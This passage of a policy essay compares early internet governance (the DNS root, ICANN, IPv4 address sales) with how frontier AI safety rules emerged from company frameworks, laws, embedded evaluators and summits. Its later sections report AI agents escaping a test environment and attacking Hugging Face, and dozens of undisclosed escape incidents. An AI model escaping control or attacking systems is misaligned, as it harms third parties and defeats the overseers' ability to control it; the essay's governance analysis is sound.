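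The selection probably makes the analogy look more useful than a wider sample would, because it includes only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations about AI. This leaves out critics who simply think the comparison is misleading. Some of the reviewed authors also point out that nuclear history happened only once. We therefore can't tell from the Baruch Plan whether better terms would have persuaded Stalin in 1946.

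## Internet addresses: early rules in a fast and mostly private domain

The system that finds websites still depends on one central list, which grew out of records kept by a graduate student. This early arrangement has lasted through rapid change and the growth of private ownership, even though new products can make an old rule irrelevant and companies can pay for an alternative. The US Congress allowed commercial traffic on the country's main research network in 1992, and private companies now own most of the internet's cables, servers and services.

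### Why the internet has one root

Computers on the internet find each other by number. The domain name system lets people use names, such as example.org, by translating them into numbers. It reads each name from the end. A program called a resolver, which an internet provider usually runs for its customers, first contacts a root server to find which computers are responsible for .org. Those computers direct it to the ones responsible for example.org, which supply the number. The root is the list of all the endings, such as .org, and the computers responsible for each.

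Anyone can publish a rival root, and a provider can switch to it by changing its resolver's settings. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of engineers, warned in its *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) that if two roots disagreed, customers of different providers could click on the same link and reach different sites. Their software could not detect the conflict, because it accepts the first answer it finds.

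Suppose that 2 percent of users rely on a rival root and a shop registers its name only there. Of every 100 people who see the shop's advertisement, 98 cannot reach its site, so it also needs a name in the main root, which leaves the rival name worth very little. If someone else later registers the same name in the main root, email meant for the shop may go to them. The rival root's operator could avoid these conflicts by copying the main root exactly, but would then have no say over any name.

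Private groups called name.space, AlterNIC and eDNS began offering names outside the main root in the mid-1990s. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from a US Commerce Department agency, noted that only a fraction of internet users could see those names and that many people were dissatisfied with the lack of competition in registering names. In these conditions, Liebowitz and Margolis would expect someone to profit from financing a switch to another root. Several groups tried, but users stayed with the main root that everyone else used.

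The engineers' argument supports having one root but does not settle who should run it. In *RFC 2826 : IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root*, the French engineer Bortzmeyer (2006) called their memo very political and described ICANN, the organisation in charge of the root, as a puppet of the American government.

### From one researcher's list to ICANN

Jon Postel was a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles when he took over the list of names and addresses for ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department. He continued to maintain the list after he moved to the University of Southern California, under contracts with the department's research agency. People came to call this work the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA, although the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) said the name described "a function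 more than an entity".

At the end of 1992 another US agency, the National Science Foundation, hired a company called Network Solutions to register names. The company also ran the root server from which the other twelve copied their data every day. Control of the root therefore depended on a researcher's reputation, a company's computer and several government contracts.

In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight other root servers to copy the list from his institute's computer instead of the company's, and they did. In a response quoted by Domain Mondo (2015), Becky Burr, a Commerce Department official, asked for the old arrangement back and for no more such tests without consultation. Within a week NTIA proposed changes that, according to Domain Mondo, ultimately increased American control. The episode showed that the root depended on which list the operators agreed to copy, and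 the government restored its authority by getting them to copy the company's again.

NTIA's policy statement of June 1998 called for a private, non-profit corporation to take over management of the domain name system. It said that governments could set policy for their own national endings, such as .fr, but that neither they nor international organisations should help manage the system as a whole. The corporation would have its headquarters in the United States, where most of the expertise was. Some critics saw this as an attempt to impose American law on the internet. NTIA answered that the corporation had to be based somewhere and that any other location would attract similar objections. That was probably true, but the location still gave American courts more power over the corporation than other countries' courts had.

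The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) began work that autumn. NTIA had set 30 September 2000 as the deadline for the government to withdraw, but it kept renewing ICANN's contract and approving every change to the root for another sixteen years. In March 2014 NTIA asked ICANN to organise a plan for ending this role, and said it would reject any plan that replaced NTIA with other governments or an intergovernmental body.

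The contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal court in Texas refused to block the change (Strickling, *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*, 2016). On 20 October, NTIA released Verisign, the company that maintains the root file, from having to get approval for changes (NTIA, *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship*, 2016). This was the only technical change to daily operations, and ICANN and Verisign had tested it for 90 days.

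In 2016 the United States made the trade Pierson described, binding itself in order to bind its rivals. It gave up its power to approve changes to the root zone, and in return the private arrangement it had designed in 1998 continued without a government in charge.

### A university with 16 million addresses

The numbers behind the names have had a different history because there were too few of them. In IPv4, the system engineers specified around 1980, an address has 32 binary digits, so there are 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible addresses. In the early years, a university or company could get a block in which only the first eight digits were fixed. The other 24 digits gave it 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, addresses, which is 1/256 of the total.

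The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got a large block of internet addresses because one of its researchers, David Clark, saw early that they would matter and asked for them. Two of the university's officers, Schmidt and Ruiz (2017), told staff and students in *Next Generation MITnet* that MIT had never used 14 million of its addresses and could sell at least eight million.

By then newcomers had few other places to get addresses. Engineers had seen around 1990 that the supply was too small, and they designed a replacement, IPv6, with about 340 trillion trillion trillion addresses. The central pool of old IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011, but in 2017 Schmidt and Ruiz still called IPv4 "the workhorse of Internet addressing". A machine with only a new address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an old address, so a new company still needed old addresses to reach everyone,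 much as Arthur's model would predict.

Holders of early blocks therefore had addresses to sell. Amazon bought about 2.7 million of MIT's addresses in April 2017, though the Internet Society (2017) could not establish the price. Two more transfers left MIT with exactly half its original block. Siddiqui (2017) worked out from public routing records that Google had acquired part of a block that once belonged to Merit Network, one of the builders of the early American research network. *Guest post on IPv4 Address market by Sandra Brown* lists DuPont, Xerox, Merck and the British government's pensions department among the other sellers.

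The price is public for one sale. Amateur radio operators received a full block in the mid-1980s for experiments, and in 2019 the non-profit that managed it sold about four million of its addresses to Amazon for $27 each. ARRL's *Sale of Amateur Radio AMPRnet TCP/IP Addresses Raised $108 million* (2020) reported the total. At $27 per address, a full block would be worth about $453 million.

The American registry allows a sale only if the buyer can show that it needs the addresses, according to IPv4.Global, a broker. This discourages hoarding but favours large buyers, because they need more addresses. *Jan 31, 2024 Amazon IPv4 data* (2024), an engineer's count, found that Amazon held about 132 million addresses, or nearly eight of the original blocks and 3 percent of the supply.

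MIT received its address block before the regional registries existed, so it had not accepted their conditions. This is a likelier reason that nobody made it return its unused addresses than the need for addresses to be unique. That need protects a block in use, because traffic would go astray if some networks recognised a new holder and others did not, but it does not protect addresses that no machine has ever used.

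MIT could sell its early addresses to fund an endowment, whereas Antarctic claimants kept claims they could neither enlarge nor easily use. The market moved addresses to organisations that wanted them more, which an administrative freeze would not have done. But latecomers paid early holders for addresses those holders had obtained by asking.

### Governments ask for a larger role

Many governments wanted more say over the root by the time the United Nations held its World Summit on the Information Society, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Geneva meeting ended without agreement on who should govern the internet. The Tunis meeting led to the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss policy but do not make binding decisions. The Tunis meeting also called for "enhanced cooperation" among governments without settling what that meant. According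 to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, some governments then hoped to create an intergovernmental internet council, but two UN working groups produced only controversial reports.

The next attempt came in December 2012 in Dubai, where 151 members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, met to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Delegates debated proposals on naming and addressing. The conference split over a disputed vote on a resolution about the internet that was not part of the treaty, as Ermert reported in *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012).

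Eighty-nine states signed the global telecom treaty and 55 did not. BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* (2012) described a bloc led by the United States on one side, and Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East on the other. The Global Network Initiative's *The Open Internet After Dubai* (2012) counted India, Kenya and Costa Rica among the opponents, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries. According to CDT's *WCIT Watch Day 11*, many of the states that refused to sign objected to provisions on security and spam and to a larger role for the ITU.

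Like the supporters of the Moon Agreement, the majority got a treaty that did not bind the states it most needed. Digital Watch's *World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12)* notes that states now follow two sets of regulations, the 1988 and 2012 texts. Telecommunications could work with two sets of rules, but signatories and non-signatories kept using the same domain name root.

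The objecting states had a reasonable case. Most internet users live outside the United States, but a private American corporation runs the address system their economies depend on, and until 2016 the US government approved changes to it. Governments are responsible for public policy at home and see no reason to have less authority over the internet than over telephones. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), developing countries complained in the 2025 UN review of a "governance deficit", in which governments and companies in richer countries increasingly make decisions that affect them.

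Engineers and their organisations reply that the network works because the people who run it make the technical decisions, with governments as one participant among several. At the UN in 2025, a speaker for the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports open standards, said that networks "must interoperate in order to function" and credited this model with decades of growth. The record supports the view that the model works, but does not show that a body with more government control would have failed, because no such body has ever run the root. The better argument against such a body is that governments that censor at home could use a seat on it to censor abroad.

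The 2025 review nearly collapsed. CircleID reports that governments challenged 55 of the 127 paragraphs in one late draft, and that the United States said it could not support the text. American technology organisations then wrote to the State Department asking it to keep supporting the existing model. Here, private companies helped preserve an early arrangement when the government that created it was wavering.

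The UN General Assembly adopted the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* without a vote on 17 December 2025. The document made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and said that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". Some governments had wanted a separate track in which they could negotiate recommendations. Instead, they got a promise to work on "a dialogue among governments with the participation of all stakeholders".

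Neither side has given up its position. According to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), India accepted the multistakeholder approach but insisted that states have the primary role in global decisions. The United States objected to any standard that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet". The next review is due in 2035, and until then the deadlock leaves ICANN in charge.

### Names stayed fixed, but conduct did not

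The root has survived the arrival of billions of users, a change in who supervises it and more than twenty years of diplomatic challenge. Governments have agreed on much less about what people may publish, who may spy on them and when a state may cut off their internet access. NTIA expected existing law to deal with these matters, and said in 1998 that its policy did not set out a system of internet "governance".

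The 2025 resolution, which has no means of enforcement, calls on states not to shut down the internet and to keep surveillance within human rights law. The United States rejected its references to disinformation and hate speech, calling them a threat to free expression, and Saudi Arabia stressed each state's right to regulate according to its own culture.

The difference arises because a single root is a coordination rule, while limits on censorship and spying are restraint rules. A government that wants to keep its citizens from reading a foreign newspaper can order providers not to translate that one name. Its people can still reach other sites, and its companies can still serve foreign customers. If it instead moved the whole country to a separate root and reassigned the name, links and email could go to the wrong place at home and abroad. Censoring within the shared system is less disruptive,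 so even a government that dislikes ICANN has little reason to leave.

The internet's rapid growth made the domain name system's root harder to replace, because each new network added users whom a rival would have to win over. The web, smartphones and video streaming did not require a new root, so their inventors had no reason to challenge it. Private ownership also made the root harder to replace once companies had built their brands on existing names. In 1998, some commenters warned NTIA that a business could not take its name from one registry to another, which would make switching expensive. However, the internet began with public money and open standards, a foundation that some writers think AI lacks.

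Trademark disputes show how far a coordination rule can support restraint. In the 1990s speculators registered companies' names as domain names, hoping to sell them to those companies, and lawsuits across borders were slow and costly. Most commenters in 1998 wanted a uniform procedure, and ICANN adopted one in 1999. Anyone who registers a .com name has to accept it, and can lose the name if a panel finds that they registered and used it in bad faith. The rule works because ICANN's registrars control the names speculators want, but they have no similar hold over a government that shuts down its own country's network.

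## Frontier AI: how company practices became rules

Companies built frontier AI and wrote its first safety rules, whereas the internet's address system began with public money and companies built on it later. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first frontier safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. By the start of 2026 the European Union and California had written much of this practice into law.

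### How the first framework worked

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had a capability threshold and a set of safeguards required for models that crossed it. Level 2 covered the models of 2023. A model reached Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed an early ability to act on its own.

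Anthropic promised to test for the next level each time the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If, for example, a test in March showed that a model had reached Level 3, but the required protection against theft would not be ready until June, Anthropic would have to stop training more powerful models until then. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's scaling outran its safety procedures.

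The pause was a rule that Anthropic had imposed on itself. Its staff ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided whether the safeguards were adequate, and no outsider had a right to check. The policy still affected what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic applied Level 3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons.

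### From one company to sixteen

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

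The Seoul text copied the structure of Anthropic's policy but let each company choose its own thresholds, so two companies could make the same promise and stop at very different points. Some signatories missed the Paris deadline, but about a dozen companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. That December, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a comparison of the components the companies' policies shared.

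Companies gave up little by signing at the time. A common format made it easier for governments and customers to compare developers, and the promise to stop would not restrict a company until it had a model it could not make safe.

### What legislators kept and what they dropped

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act gives few details on how to do this, so a code of practice published in July 2025 supplies them.

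The code's chapter on safety follows the company frameworks closely. A signatory defines levels of risk, tests its models against them, and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but they still have to comply with the Act. A latecomer with a large enough model must either produce a document in roughly the form Anthropic devised or persuade the European Commission that it has met the same duties another way.

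California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which adds an audit requirement for frontier developers that the other two states had left out.

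| Element | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Act and code, 2025 | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Company sets them | Copied | Copied, with four risks that every signatory must examine | Copied |
| Tests | Company tests at fixed intervals | Copied without the intervals | Copied, with outside evaluators added in most cases | Altered: company describes its tests and publishes a summary of results |
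| Safeguards | Specified for each level | Altered: company describes its own | Altered: enough to make the risk acceptable | Altered: company describes its own |
| Stopping | Pause training if safeguards are not ready | Copied: no development or deployment above the threshold | Copied: no going ahead unless the risk is acceptable | Left out |
| Incident reports to government | None | None | Added | Added |
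| Penalty | None | None | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

Legislators in California and New York had tried to ban the release of dangerous models. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban, but the final version, rewritten to resemble California's law, kept the disclosure requirements and dropped the ban.

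California can now punish a company for breaking its own framework, which nobody could do in 2023. But the company still writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that found a promise too burdensome could drop it before it applied, without breaking the law.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after California's law took effect, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. It had already written a separate document to comply with that law, and it described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026).

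*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic argued some commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Otherwise, the company might fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it had acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

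Suppose, using invented figures, that a six-month pause costs a company 20 in lost sales if its rivals also pause, but 60 if they do not, because customers switch to those rivals. The company values the added safety at 40 if everyone pauses, but at only 10 if it pauses alone, since rivals will release equally dangerous models anyway. It therefore gains 20 from a joint pause and loses 50 from pausing alone. Such a company would support a pause that bound everyone but refuse to promise one by itself.

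Critics responded that a promise to stop was useful only if it held under competition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises deserve any trust. He also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that earlier versions of the policy let the company revise it and warned that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards. That is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a contract, but a weaker one to people who had relied on the pledge, since the competition Anthropic cited in 2026 was entirely foreseeable in 2023. The pledge ended after 29 months. Only Anthropic could say whether a pause was close at that point, so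 the episode shows that the company would not keep the commitment in place, but not that it refused a pause the pledge required.

GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards, but that it now presented some future ones, including a very demanding standard of security against theft, as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promises less about when the company would stop, but commits it to explaining more about its risks. The policy contains a roadmap of safety goals and provides for regular risk reports, with rules for outside review.

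Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, four and a half months later. A company can revise its own rules several times a year, while all 29 consultative parties must ratify an amendment to the Antarctic Treaty.

### Testing by governments

Inspection could make a weak promise more credible by showing outsiders whether a company keeps it. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced public institutes, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test frontier models. The government chooses the testers, but they need the developer's consent to run a test, and neither institute can stop a release. The public sees at least some of the findings, since the two institutes published a joint assessment of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024.

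President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that encouraged developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A consultant cited by PPC Land (2026) said Trump had been due to sign the stricter draft in May but delayed after industry pushback. By this account, companies influenced the terms of inspection before it started.

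The administration kept its framework for these reviews confidential. In a letter to Trump on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked him to publish it. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers test, who sees their results or what happens if a model does badly. The order only encourages access, so it has little legal force, but a company may find it hard to refuse a government that is also a customer and can regulate it in other ways.

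The European Commission has much stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect in August 2026. As with the Antarctic right of inspection, the inspecting side chooses the inspectors, but the Commission can also impose fines.

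### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

Private evaluators used to work mostly from outside, on terms the developer set. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 through a remote connection. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and supplied a version without the usual safeguards. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for what it published.

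METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered more than individual models. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal systems and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a confidential report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information could appear in the public version.

Pressure for closer inspection grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge on 12 September. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access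 In AI Safety Push*, Reuters found that in the difficult negotiations that followed, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR will publish its conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

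The other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at a middle level will receive more information and be free to publish, subject to redactions. Anthropic decides each evaluator's level.

Anthropic also chooses the evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that they need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they examine. Yet one evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company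 it assesses, a standard Accenture would not meet.

### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on access, disputes and publication. The individual agreements differ a good deal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's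 board will receive the complete findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released. If Transluce found that an internal model routinely deceived its supervisors, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not. Transluce has promised, though, to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

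Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

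METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work more than independent assessment. He welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

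Other critics focus on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to speak to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her comments and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

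OpenAI's relations with its staff make this restriction more worrying. That autumn it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear losing their jobs will tell an inspector less.

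Time is a further constraint. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days in total at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and found the agents' work often wrong or overconfident. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Antarctic inspectors could look into every room of a station in a day, but a frontier developer produces more records than a small team can read.

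If an embedded evaluator finds a serious danger, the main consequence is publicity. Before the OpenAI agreement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions about development.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary document is one page long, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control.

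Each company monitors its models during training and use for behavior such as attempts to break into other systems. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the findings go to the board committee. The accord does not appoint a government auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards themselves. The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores the audit findings.

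Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the text does not say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them. It could also agree to examine only cybersecurity, and customers might mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai's firm sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the gaps she describes are real.

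The accord could still influence later law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that writing the four layers into law "may make sense" later. If Congress did so, it would start from a text the six companies had already accepted, as one would expect from Rabitz's account of soft law.

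The accord also let OpenAI choose to be judged by a weaker standard than Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

### The charge that companies are writing their own rules

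*The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) compares the broader plans that three chief executives published in June and July 2026.

Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator of aircraft safety. Outside testers would have to examine every AI model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The government could block a release and fine a company in proportion to its revenue.

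Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry would fund the new body, and developers would submit models to it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a requirement. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set global standards and make access to the technology depend on meeting them.

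Görgen, a Brazilian government policy specialist, sees the plans as parts of one regime whose institutions were "pre-designed by the regulated". He objects that no legislature voted on the American arrangements, and fears that rules made in Washington and allied forums will serve the countries that make them and leave others to deal with the consequences. He also cites an analyst who called the June executive order an involuntary system of prior licensing, which suggests that the order's voluntary wording understates the pressure on companies.

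CNBC reported a similar criticism, that letting AI companies write the rules is like asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the underlying problem was money, because somebody has to pay the evaluators.

The companies reply that they want public institutions to take part. When Trump signed the June order, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that safety frameworks should continue to be developed "through democratic institutions", with technical expertise and broad input (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It says evaluators therefore need privileged access to check its claims on the public's behalf.

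The criticism applies unevenly to the three plans. Amodei's would let a government stop Anthropic from selling a product. A company seeking only to protect itself would be unlikely to propose that, though high testing costs could also hold back smaller rivals. Hassabis's regulator would depend on money from the companies it examined. Görgen's objection applies most strongly to Altman's forum, because a country that had no part in setting the standards could lose access to the technology for failing to meet them.

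On 2 June, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, whose first title covers frontier AI governance. Until a federal law passes, most binding American rules come from state law.

### California takes a safety promise to court

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleges that its safety promises were deceptive and wants a judge to order it to change its practices. He is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which are much older and broader grounds than the new rules for frontier developers.

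The complaint alleges that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but admitted to investigators that there had been over 80, as Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is correct, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures left out about two-thirds of the incidents, which an investigator with a subpoena was able to learn about. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI developer had identified, and that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it.

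California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalty would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models or to surrender profits would matter far more.

The case has yet to go to trial. If Bonta wins, a company's public statements about safety could become enforceable even where no AI law requires them. Companies would then find it harder to ignore their existing promises, but they would also have a reason to make new ones vaguer. California requires large developers to publish a framework, so they cannot avoid the risk by saying nothing, but they can still leave out any commitment as specific as the pause Anthropic promised in 2023.

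## Frontier AI: what states have tried to settle between themselves

California can sue OpenAI, but it has no power over a model that a Chinese company trains in Hangzhou. Only an agreement between governments could cover both companies, and the Antarctic Treaty suggests what one might contain.

A claim freeze for AI would leave open which country is to lead and stop new work from changing the answer. A right of inspection would let one government send its experts into another country's data centres without asking permission. A consultative meeting would regularly bring the leading AI states together and give them a procedure for adopting rules.

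By early December 2026 no such freeze existed, and no government had a right to inspect another's AI. The European Commission comes closest, because it can examine models that American and Chinese companies offer in the EU, but this power is little help with models that a company uses only in its home country. Governments have done much more to consult each other.

### Summits with changing hosts and subjects

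The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also supported an international scientific report on those risks. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led the report since then.

In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for the level of capability at which a model's risks would become severe. China did not sign. The agreement was the most demanding promise governments made at any of the summits, and it depended on the next host taking it up.

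France, the next host, gave more attention to jobs, access and the environment. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 governments and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which contained no shared thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and dealt too lightly with national security.

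In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 governments, again including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, but its commitments were voluntary. Over four summits the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the declarations focused less on the dangers that had prompted the first meeting. Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, the AI summits have no rule on who may vote and no procedure for turning a recommendation into a binding measure, so each host can choose new subjects and drop old ones.

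Cooperation among the government institutes that test models has been steadier. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, held the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco in November 2024. In an early joint exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so they didn't need the company's permission. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement" and "evaluation".

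A shared testing method is a coordination rule, since each institute can use another's results only if both measure the same thing. The network's methods could therefore spread even among governments that disagree about regulation. But they would not require anyone to withhold a model that tested badly, and China is not a member of the network.

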